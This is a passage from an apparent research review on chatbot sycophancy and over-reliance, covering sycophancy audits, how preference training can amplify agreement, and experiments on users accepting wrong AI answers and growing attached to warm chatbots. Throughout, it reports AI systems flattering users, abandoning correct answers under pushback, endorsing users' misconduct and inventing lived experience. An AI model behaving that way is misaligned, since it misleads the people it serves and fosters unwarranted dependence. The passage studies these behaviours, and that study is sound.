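Other audits show less progress. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses from three generations of Google's Gemini on a five-point scale of sycophancy. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42, while the generation between them did worse. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, gave ten models 20 real conflicts from work and private life, and had the models rate one another's replies for excessive validation on a seven-point scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM 5.1 and Doubao Seed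 1.8 had the highest averages, all above 4.3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest. Gemini scores near the bottom of Keough's scale but is among the most sycophantic models in Yu and Rau's test. The two audits used different Gemini versions and scales, and also measured different behaviour.

### Four ways to measure sycophancy

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several behaviours. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 studied open agreement with a user's factual errors, while only one studied subtle deference to the user's supposed competence.

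The oldest kind of audit measures how often a model agrees with a belief the user has stated. The user describes their background and opinions, then asks the model to choose between two positions. A model that ignored the user's views would agree about half the time. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran this test on three small open models and found that the finished versions agreed with the user 92% to 94% of the time.

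A second kind of audit measures whether a model changes its answer when the user objects. In the benchmark SycEval, the model answers a question about mathematics or medicine, and the user then objects with increasing force, ending with a made-up citation. In Yang and colleagues' study, the three models abandoned correct answers at rates of 43% to 68%.

Other tests measure whether models endorse the user's conduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases. The forum's vote is a reasonable guide to social norms, but disagreeing with it does not make a model factually wrong.

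Sycophancy is subtlest when a chatbot accepts the user's framing. If someone asks how to make a partner stop seeing old friends, a reply that suggests tactics accepts the goal without saying so. The ELEPHANT benchmark measures this, along with emotional validation and avoidance of direct guidance, against a baseline of human replies.

A model can do well on one sycophancy test and badly on another. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers, whereas ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between the separate tests in another benchmark, Syco-bench. Experts also disagree about which responses are sycophantic. *Sycophancy as Material Failure under Pushback Loading* (2026) reports that 94.3% of the 106 experts Ye and colleagues surveyed considered sycophancy a significant problem, but their agreement on individual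 cases was only 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly accepted flattery as sycophantic but were divided over a soft tone or withheld criticism.

The tests also differ in their relevance to over-reliance. A chatbot that agrees with a false belief or a loaded question can falsely confirm what the user thinks, which standard reliance measures leave out. When a chatbot abandons a correct answer under pushback, the user has already rejected that answer. This is closer to under-reliance followed by false reassurance, so finding that a chatbot often gives way under pushback is weak evidence that it encourages users to defer to it.

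Small details of a test can change its result. SycEval reported that models give way more often when the user's objection comes before their answer than after it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the milder early objections named a specific alternative answer, while the late ones said only that the model was wrong. In its tests of small open models, naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. The paper also notes that a model that gives way in 20% of attempts will appear never to do so if the tester records only its most likely answer. DarkBench took one answer per prompt at the most predictable setting, so it may have missed some behaviour.

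*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that automated judges disagreed on 9% to 14% of tutoring answers, mostly those that mixed kindness and correction. Yet Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found that research on sycophancy did not evaluate how people perceive the replies.

### How training can produce sycophancy

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of training on human approval, developers train a "reward model" to predict which of two answers people prefer. A bias towards agreement can enter here without anyone intending it. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high predicted rewards, while keeping it close to the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version in which

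new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

and β stands for how strongly training favours reward. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and each answer either agrees with it or corrects it. It follows that

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones. Sycophancy rises if m₁ is larger. As an invented example, take a model that agrees 30% of the time, set β to 1, and let every agreeing answer score one point more than every correcting answer. The odds rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now agrees 54% of the time.

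Raters might favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. To find out how often reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring answer from several candidates, sycophancy increased on those prompts but decreased on the rest. This also fits OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback in its GPT-4o update of April 2025.

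Yang and colleagues question whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three models with publicly available copies from each stage of training, which let them compare each model before and after preference training. This stage came after the models had learned to predict text and imitate example conversations. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses before and after preference training.

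| Measure | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Agreeing with the user's opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Social sycophancy (ELEPHANT) | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. The models were also trained on 7 to 43 times as many example conversations as preference examples.

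The two papers are compatible, since Shapira and colleagues explain how preference training can add sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues measure how much it added in three cases. Yang's team also found that the preferred answers in the training data were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones, as Shapira and colleagues' account would predict. The conclusion Yang's team reached is limited by the small size of the models. Human approval may also have had an indirect influence, because larger models that had gone through preference training wrote many of the example conversations.

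Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training data may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' preferences. Either source would count as part of the design under the working definition of engineered reliance, but the difference matters more for the remedy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, so that preference training leaves the model no more sycophantic than before. In the models that Yang and colleagues tested, this would still leave a great deal of sycophancy, so developers would also have to change the earlier training data.

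### What an audit can establish

An audit can show that a product has a feature, and comparing products or releases can show that the feature is avoidable. The fall in Grok's violation rate, for example, makes it harder for a company to argue that chatbots inevitably behave this way. Grok-4.7 would still be a poor reference design for an experiment on Grok-3, because the two models differ in far more than their manner.

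An audit cannot show engineered reliance, because it does not measure how much people rely on the chatbot. People may discount constant flattery from a chatbot but believe a single reassurance when they are deciding whether to see a doctor, so counting manipulative cues is a poor substitute for measuring effects. Huang and colleagues accept this limit and call the behaviours they count "precursors of harm". They infer the link to harm from court cases and from psychological research on how flattery and self-disclosure create liking. *AI Watchdog* describes a newer benchmark, ImpactBench, as extending evaluation to human outcomes, but ImpactBench simulates conversations, which can't replace observing people.

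An audit may not test the product that people use. Companies give their chatbots hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, which Kran and colleagues could not systematically test. Huang and colleagues sent each message without a system prompt. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* examines a related case, in which businesses instruct their website chatbots to steer customers. Such a chatbot could behave badly even if the underlying model had passed every audit.

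### Whether friendliness is a dark pattern

Some of the behaviours in these audits may not be dark patterns. DarkBench, for example, counts writing an essay in favour of starvation diets on request as harmful generation. The essay is dangerous, but the model has followed the user's choice instead of steering it.

Friendliness is harder to judge as a dark pattern. When the user in a DarkBench prompt asked for a daily chat, Llama 3 70B said it would be delighted, while Claude Opus said it could not commit to this. Kran and colleagues use the exchange to illustrate user retention, although the user had requested the daily chats. They also cite research in which human-like chatbots eased loneliness and reduced suicidal thoughts.

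An audit that treats all warmth as sycophancy would miss a distinction that users can make. Yu and Rau asked about 1,000 participants to rate replies at five levels, from critical to effusive. Ratings of warmth generally peaked at the middle level, where the reply was mildly supportive, and trust fell once replies became flattering. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that people trusted sycophantic replies more. Warmth and sycophancy are also not fully separable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people viewed an excited manner positively and an obsequious one less so, but also that sycophancy was linked with perceived empathy.

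The objection is much weaker when a chatbot misleads users about what it is, for example by inventing a childhood, which is deceptive whatever its tone. Huang and colleagues' overall rate combines such claims with milder habits, such as saying "we" when talking about humans. Their code also allows an informed adult to request role-play. Auditors could avoid much of the dispute by reporting deception separately from warmth.

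Whether a warm manner is a dark pattern depends on how it affects people's choices, which an audit does not measure. Even a manner that nobody would call manipulative could lead users to accept more wrong answers, and it would then produce engineered reliance without being a dark pattern.

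## Experiments on accepting wrong answers

Testing whether people believe a chatbot requires an experiment with people, because audits record only how the chatbot behaves. Researchers usually mix wrong answers with right ones and count how many people accept the wrong ones. Most of these experiments are well suited to studying ordinary automation bias because the system states its answer without flattery or friendliness. Other experiments give different groups the same answers in different styles, or with and without an explanation, so the difference between groups measures the effect of the design.

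### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested physicians who had training in AI and were free to ignore its advice. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial ran from June to August 2025. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's registration, names the model as ChatGPT-4o. Each physician worked through six diagnostic cases. One group received error-free advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors on three of the cases. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

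The newsletter describes the gap as a 14-point reduction caused by exposure to AI. The two averages are 11.6 points apart, so the larger figure may include a statistical adjustment. More importantly, both groups had the AI, so the trial compared good advice with partly bad advice. If the groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. Over-reliance may not explain all of that gap, because good advice also helps doctors who would have missed the diagnosis alone. The group given errors lacked that help on three cases, so it would score lower even if nobody abandoned a correct diagnosis. The trial also couldn't measure how much the training helped, because both groups had it.

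Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the first problem by having 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each before seeing any advice. For each question, the physicians then saw an answer from a system called CORA, with links to the guidelines, textbooks and case reports it had retrieved, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

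Chanda and colleagues applied the two measures from Schemmer and colleagues. The physicians accepted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where they had been wrong and CORA was right (RAIR). They kept their own answer in 64.6% of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong (RSR), and gave it up in the other 17. The remaining six of the 23 harmful changes happened even though CORA's answer was right.

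The physicians lost more by not adopting CORA's correct answers than by accepting its wrong ones. In 61 cases, they had been wrong and failed to adopt CORA's correct answer. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians did by using their judgement. An assessment that counted only the wrong answers they accepted would make them seem too trusting. A hospital might still worry more about the 17 cases, because in those the patient would have been better off without the system.

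### Time pressure, effort and attitudes to AI

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an image-recognition program's estimates on the screen. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of genetic test. The experts overturned their own correct judgements in 38 of 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, even though the program had no conversational manner.

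Half of the estimates came with a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned a correct judgement 19 times in 280 both with the countdown and without it. When they did, their final estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Across all the assisted estimates, experts gave the program's figure more weight when they were short of time.

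The 7% is not comparable with the physicians' one in three. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, including those where the program was right or the expert had already been wrong, whereas Chanda and colleagues counted only cases where the physician was right and the system was wrong. Experts also vary in how they judge such images, and no group repeated the task without the program after the two-week gap, so some of the 38 might have changed anyway.

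Reliance also depends on how much work it takes to disagree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures and put errors in some of them. Half of the participants only had to mark each figure as correct or incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected one. The extra step made people accept more wrong figures but also reject fewer correct ones. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a model that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

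Attitudes to AI also predicted participants' errors. At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey on AI and automation. Those with favourable views missed more of the AI's errors. Sceptics rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so those with favourable views may have missed more errors partly for another reason, such as having less practice with tables.

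Some of the missed errors had little to do with deference. Participants caught 82% of the errors with misspelt or invented figures, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules. The rules were on the screen, so participants technically had contrary evidence, but many probably did not see that it contradicted the figure. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong.

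This last result is surprising, since people might be expected to grow wary of a system that starts badly. In an experiment by Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, they did. The 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, of which it got one, three or five wrong. They then said how much they would pay to use the tool on new tasks, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. It was a weak reaction, because a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth up to 45 cents per attempt in this game and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may explain why even the highest bids were low.)

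The difference probably arose because Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of the tool's successes and failures, whereas people in the emissions task had to spot the errors themselves. Chatbot users usually have to spot errors themselves too, and they can hardly become more careful in response to mistakes they have not noticed.

### Testing the machine label

An experimenter can test for deference to machines as such by giving people the same help from a human and from a supposed machine. Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, asked 48 people 20 questions about wilderness survival over a messaging app. Half the participants dealt with "Hugo", presented as a researcher, and half with "COCCO", presented as a chatbot. An experimenter sent the messages in both cases, following the same script. On half of the questions, the assistant was to contradict the participant's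 answer, whatever it was, and offer a chance to change it.

Participants changed their answers 63.7% of the time when the chatbot contradicted them and 31% of the time when the human did. The difference was larger when the disagreement came without a hint. Participants then changed their answers half the time when the chatbot disagreed and 12.8% of the time when the human did, although they had learned nothing new about the question.

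The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the label, because COCCO and Hugo also differed in other ways. COCCO replied in about 2 seconds and Hugo in about 12. Hugo had a smiling photograph and a typing indicator, and his wording varied more. Participants may also have guessed that the study was about the chatbot and thought they were supposed to cooperate with it, though Amiot and colleagues consider this unlikely. A cleaner version would send identical messages at the same speed and change only the name. Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game came closer to this.

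Amiot and colleagues also do not separate changes to a right answer from changes to a wrong one. Their result therefore shows more reliance on the supposed chatbot, COCCO, but not necessarily more over-reliance. It does suggest that people can defer to a machine without any social appeal. Participants wrote longer messages to Hugo, explained their reasoning to him and said goodbye, yet they followed him less than COCCO. Those who deferred to COCCO most often tended to rate it as more helpful, but also to believe they had scored badly.

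### Warmth and the decision to check

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested the effect of a chatbot's warm manner when people are free to look things up. Their 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave each participant three right and three wrong answers, with the wrong ones assigned to questions at random. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the planted wrong answer was Asian elephants.

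The researchers also randomly assigned each participant a neutral or a warm chatbot for all six questions. To keep the information the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral one's opening answers. The warm answers began with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional language, and ended with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants could ask the chatbot questions, press a button for a web search or open any other site, including other chatbots. A browser extension logged the pages they visited.

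Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mainly on the person. For each of the six questions, 82 participants opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 never opened one. The question itself and whether the chatbot was right made little difference, though people were more likely to search the web when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult an outside source and more likely to go back to the chatbot that had given them the answer. Warmth had no clear effect on checking, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect in either direction.

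Checking also had limited benefits. The number of ordinary web pages people opened did not predict their accuracy. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose wrong answers that were the most common misleading answers in search results, so participants who looked for confirmation could easily find it. People who visited more AI tools were more accurate overall, and Yazan and colleagues suggest checking with a second AI. But individual participants were no more accurate on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so the advantage may come from the kind of person who consults several tools rather than from consulting them.

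Warmth did make people more likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answers, roughly doubling the odds. A participant with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a two-in-three chance with the warm one. The data are compatible with anything from a very small effect to nearly a fourfold increase in the odds. Few participants seemed aware of any influence. When asked how they had decided what to trust, only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth, and four of those counted it against the chatbot.

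Despite this, warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy, even on the questions where the chatbot was wrong. The test format may partly explain why. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose one of the other two wrong ones. If warmth led some of them to choose the chatbot's wrong answer instead, agreement would rise without accuracy falling. This could not happen on a yes-or-no question, where every additional agreement with a wrong answer is an additional error.

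The analysis may also have understated the effect. Yazan and colleagues excluded people who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes, because they seemed to have made no real effort. Some of them may have been the most over-reliant people in the sample. The researchers also adjusted for general trust in chatbots, but they measured it only after the task, and the chatbot's warm manner might have raised it by then.

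### Why a test needs right answers too

In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, warmth raised agreement with right answers almost as much as agreement with wrong ones. The coefficients were 0.66 for right answers and 0.72 for wrong ones, each with a standard error of about 0.35. Only the second was statistically significant, which is why the paper emphasises wrong answers, but the two are so close that the experiment gives no reason to think warmth affects agreement with wrong answers more. If the experiment had used only wrong answers, it would have shown that warmth doubles the odds of agreeing with errors, and researchers might have concluded that warmth makes people worse at recognising them, which the full data do not support.

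A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a company considers two changes to its plain style. The first makes people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The second, perhaps making the chatbot sound most certain when it is guessing, leads people to accept more of its wrong answers but no more of its right ones.

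| | Plain manner | General persuasion | Misplaced certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 90) | 63 (70%) | 72 (80%) | 63 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 4 (40%) | 5 (50%) | 5 (50%) |

Both changes raise acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 50%, so a test using only wrong answers would score them the same. But general persuasion also leads users to accept nine more right answers for each additional wrong one, while misplaced certainty increases acceptance of wrong answers only. A designer could defend general persuasion in a film quiz, but the defence would fail for drug doses if accepting a wrong answer did more than nine times as much harm as accepting a right one did good.

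The balance also depends on how often the system is wrong. Most laboratory experiments include far more errors than a good chatbot makes, because they would otherwise need very large samples. If half of the answers in the example were wrong, general persuasion would lead people to accept five more right answers and five more wrong ones, so they would gain nothing on average. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong half the time. Its manner had no effect on overall accuracy, as we would expect if it made people more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The result is therefore little evidence about accuracy in ordinary use.

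A generally persuasive feature, which makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, can still produce engineered reliance, since some people accept errors they would have rejected from the plain version. But removing it would also make people accept fewer correct answers, so the company has to ask whether it can keep that benefit some other way, for example by signalling confidence only where the system is usually right. A company gives up nothing useful by removing a feature that raises acceptance of errors only.

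### Doubt, explanations and citations

Expressions of doubt should in principle help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced over-reliance in an experiment that used medical questions and let people consult other sources. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, participants with the AI looked things up less than those without it. Those with the AI who did search agreed blindly less often and were more accurate, but the AI group as a whole was still less accurate than the group without it.

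Whether hedging improves people's judgement depends on which answers the chatbot hedges. If it hedges every answer, people may accept fewer wrong answers simply because they accept fewer answers overall. If it hedges mainly when it is likely to be wrong, the hedges can help people decide which answers to doubt. An experiment on hedging should therefore report how often the chatbot hedged right and wrong answers, and how people responded to each.

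There is less direct evidence on whether a confident manner makes people more likely to accept wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse. They also cite research by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which chatbot users felt confident even when their accuracy was low, and some explained that the answers "sounded reasonable". But extroversion involves more than confidence, and chatbots differ from search engines in many ways, so neither result shows what would happen if a chatbot gave the same wrong answer in a more certain tone.

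Explanations can improve or worsen people's judgments. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews, explanations helped people accept correct advice and did not clearly make them accept more errors. Si and colleagues (2024), whose study Yazan and colleagues describe, found that people who checked claims with ChatGPT's explanations were faster than people who read Wikipedia passages and about as accurate, but did worse when the explanation was wrong.

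Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations might backfire. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI that was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's estimate. Afterwards, everyone rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

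People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and assigned it more of the responsibility. Both beliefs were associated with abandoning more correct judgements for the AI's wrong ones. Matschak and colleagues argue that a person who feels less responsible has less reason to check. Among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent adopted fewer errors. Overall, though, people who found the AI more transparent adopted more of its errors. They also adopted more of its correct advice, and the two overall associations were almost identical in size (0.173 and 0.174). As with warmth, people seem to have become more receptive to the AI in general.

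This account is plausible, but the experiment supports it less firmly than Matschak and colleagues imply. They randomly assigned only the explanations and measured transparency, trust and responsibility after the task, so people who had often followed the AI may have justified this to themselves by calling it competent and responsible. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and adopting wrong advice was only 0.105, which could well be due to chance in a sample of 200. The study is better evidence for how over-reliance might develop than for the claim that adding explanations causes it.

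Chatbot citations raise a similar problem, because a link can make an answer look as though someone has already checked it. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to judge whether each source supported CORA's answer, separately from whether they thought the answer was right. The table groups the physicians' reactions by whether they judged that the source supported the answer.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
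|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one, and in only 2 of 25 when no source did. These are small numbers, but the difference is very large. It shows that the physicians looked at the evidence rather than deferring blindly, and were misled when it appeared to support an error. A definition of automation bias that depends on overlooking contrary information fits this poorly, because the physicians were using information the system had supplied.

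It is less clear that the citations caused the change, because Chanda and colleagues did not vary them at random. A wrong answer that seems to have support may also be more plausible, which would tempt physicians even without links. Some physicians may also have rated a source as supportive because the answer had already convinced them. To settle this, a study would have to show the same wrong answers with the sources to some physicians and without them to others.

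Citations were useful overall. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when its sources seemed to support its answer, compared with 65.8% when they did not. Physicians who trusted an answer because its sources seemed to support it were therefore using a good but fallible cue. Removing the links would keep physicians from being misled when the cue fails, but would also take away the cue. It might be better to prevent the system from attaching sources that do not establish its answer.

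### Plain interfaces are also designs

Every system in these experiments reflected design choices. CORA displayed citations, and Rosbach and colleagues' program marked the cells it had detected and showed examples to explain its estimate. The physicians and pathologists all answered alone first, which chatbot users seldom do. Their error rates are specific to those interfaces and tasks, so a company cannot treat 7% or 35% as the amount of over-reliance that human nature would produce with any product. Even in the emissions experiment, where the form had no conversational appeal, a single text box changed how many errors people let through.

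Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable because the basic interface affects both groups equally. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, everyone saw the chatbot's answer before they could search, which may have anchored them to it. Any anchoring would have affected the warm and neutral groups alike, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Amiot and colleagues' comparison has the same strength, except that speed and wording varied along with the label.

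The objection does change how to interpret Yazan and colleagues' estimate. Participants rated the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 out of 7, above the middle of the scale, and the warm one's at 5.66. The experiment compared a very friendly chatbot with a fairly friendly one. With a colder version, it might have found a larger effect of warmth, or participants might have rejected more of the chatbot's correct answers. The doubled odds apply to the difference in warmth between these two versions, and nobody has measured the effect across the rest of the scale.

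The finding that checking depends mainly on the user is more open to doubt, because the chatbots varied so little in design. Yazan and colleagues' participants differed widely in their trust and habits, but the two chatbots differed only in tone. Both gave their answer at once, with a search button below it. Most of the variation in checking was therefore bound to come from the users. A chatbot that withheld its answer until people had written down their own, or that showed two conflicting sources side by side, might have changed the behaviour of the 63 people who never opened a web page.

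## Experiments on attachment, return and leaving a conversation

A chatbot can also influence how often people come back to it, how they feel when a conversation ends and whom they ask for advice next. Researchers cannot detect these effects by planting wrong answers, so they ask people about their feelings and intentions, or observe whether they stay in the conversation. In the main experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to a warm or cold chatbot, a flattering or critical one, or one that let them leave or tried to stop them. Random assignment makes the results good evidence about the effect of design, though the outcomes are often only indirectly related to over-reliance.

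"Attachment" here means a felt bond, which can show as sadness when a conversation ends. Psychologists usually mean something stronger. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review of 12 studies in which people formed meaningful connections with robots and chatbots. The studies did not show true attachment or behavioural addiction. Even so, some users grieve when an update changes their AI companion's personality, as Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues*.

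### Warmth at five strengths

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a social bond, such as humour, simulated emotion, self-disclosure and claims of lived experience. They varied this behaviour in Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with a steering vector, a direction they added to the model's internal activations as it produced each reply. They trained the vector on pairs of replies to the same message, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. A multiplier set the vector's strength, and the trials used five values in steps of 0.5, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (warmest).

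Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to abandon them. The researchers simulated users who asked for a friendlier or more tool-like manner halfway through a conversation. Models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although this test used stronger settings than the trials did.

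In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned how strongly relationship-seeking the model was, whether participants discussed personal and emotional matters or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between one session and a month of sessions are only suggestive.

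Each week, participants in the main trial rated how sad they felt that their conversations had finished, on a scale from 0 to 100. This rating, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, was 6.0 points higher on average with the two warm settings than with the two cold ones. Attachment peaked at the moderately warm setting (+0.5) and was lower at the warmest, which people also liked less. An evaluator who compared only the two extremes could therefore underestimate the effect of a moderately warm product. Memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference, although participants clearly noticed it.

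Commercial models have been moving towards that peak. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and scores rose by almost one point a year. The median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about +0.28 on the steered model. This comparison covers only the models' replies, so it does not show that commercial products create the same attachment, and it includes no models from 2026.

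The 6-point difference is between warm and cold models, so the effect of adding warmth to an ordinary assistant may well be smaller. The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, raising its score on a sycophancy test from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Some of the attachment may therefore come from the chatbot agreeing with people rather than acting like a friend.

### Liking and wanting

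Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a person can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the chatbot after each conversation, and wanting by separation distress.

In the first session, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, partly as people tired of the warm models and grew to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed throughout. Over the same month, separation distress rose by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and faster with the warmer models. People also felt less and less understood by the AI, particularly when it was warm.

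Separation distress rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the chatbot. Some of this may be sadness at finishing a month-long routine, but that would not explain why distress rose faster with warm models, since everyone's routine ended at the same time.

Kirk and colleagues also looked at how each participant's liking and wanting of the chatbot changed over time. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more but wanted it less, and 23% wanted it more but liked it less. The researchers treat this last pattern as a sign of dependency, and estimate that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed it. The data don't fully support that label, because the classification uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose wanting rose slightly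 is classified the same way as someone whose feelings changed a great deal in those directions.

To check the self-reports against behaviour, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% did so, and they reported more separation distress than those who left immediately (66 points against 36). The warm and cold groups did not differ significantly overall in how often they said goodbye, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model. The evidence for an effect of warmth is therefore weaker on this outcome, the only one that did not rely on ratings.

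After four weeks with a warm model, people rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later. Neither warm nor cold models produced a detectable difference in emotional or social health. (Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness, but their comparison concerns using AI at all and not its manner.)

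### Manner and topic

The trial also randomly assigned conversation topics, so it can compare the effect of a design feature with the effect of how people use the AI. The table shows both effects in points on 100-point scales.

| Outcome | Warm model instead of cold | Emotional topics instead of political |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
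| Expecting to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Finding the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

The topic had more influence than the model's manner on what people did with the AI, although manner had the most influence on how they saw it. Emotional topics raised reliance about three times as much as warmth did, and the effect of warmth was only just statistically significant. The gap in reliance between emotional and other topics grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

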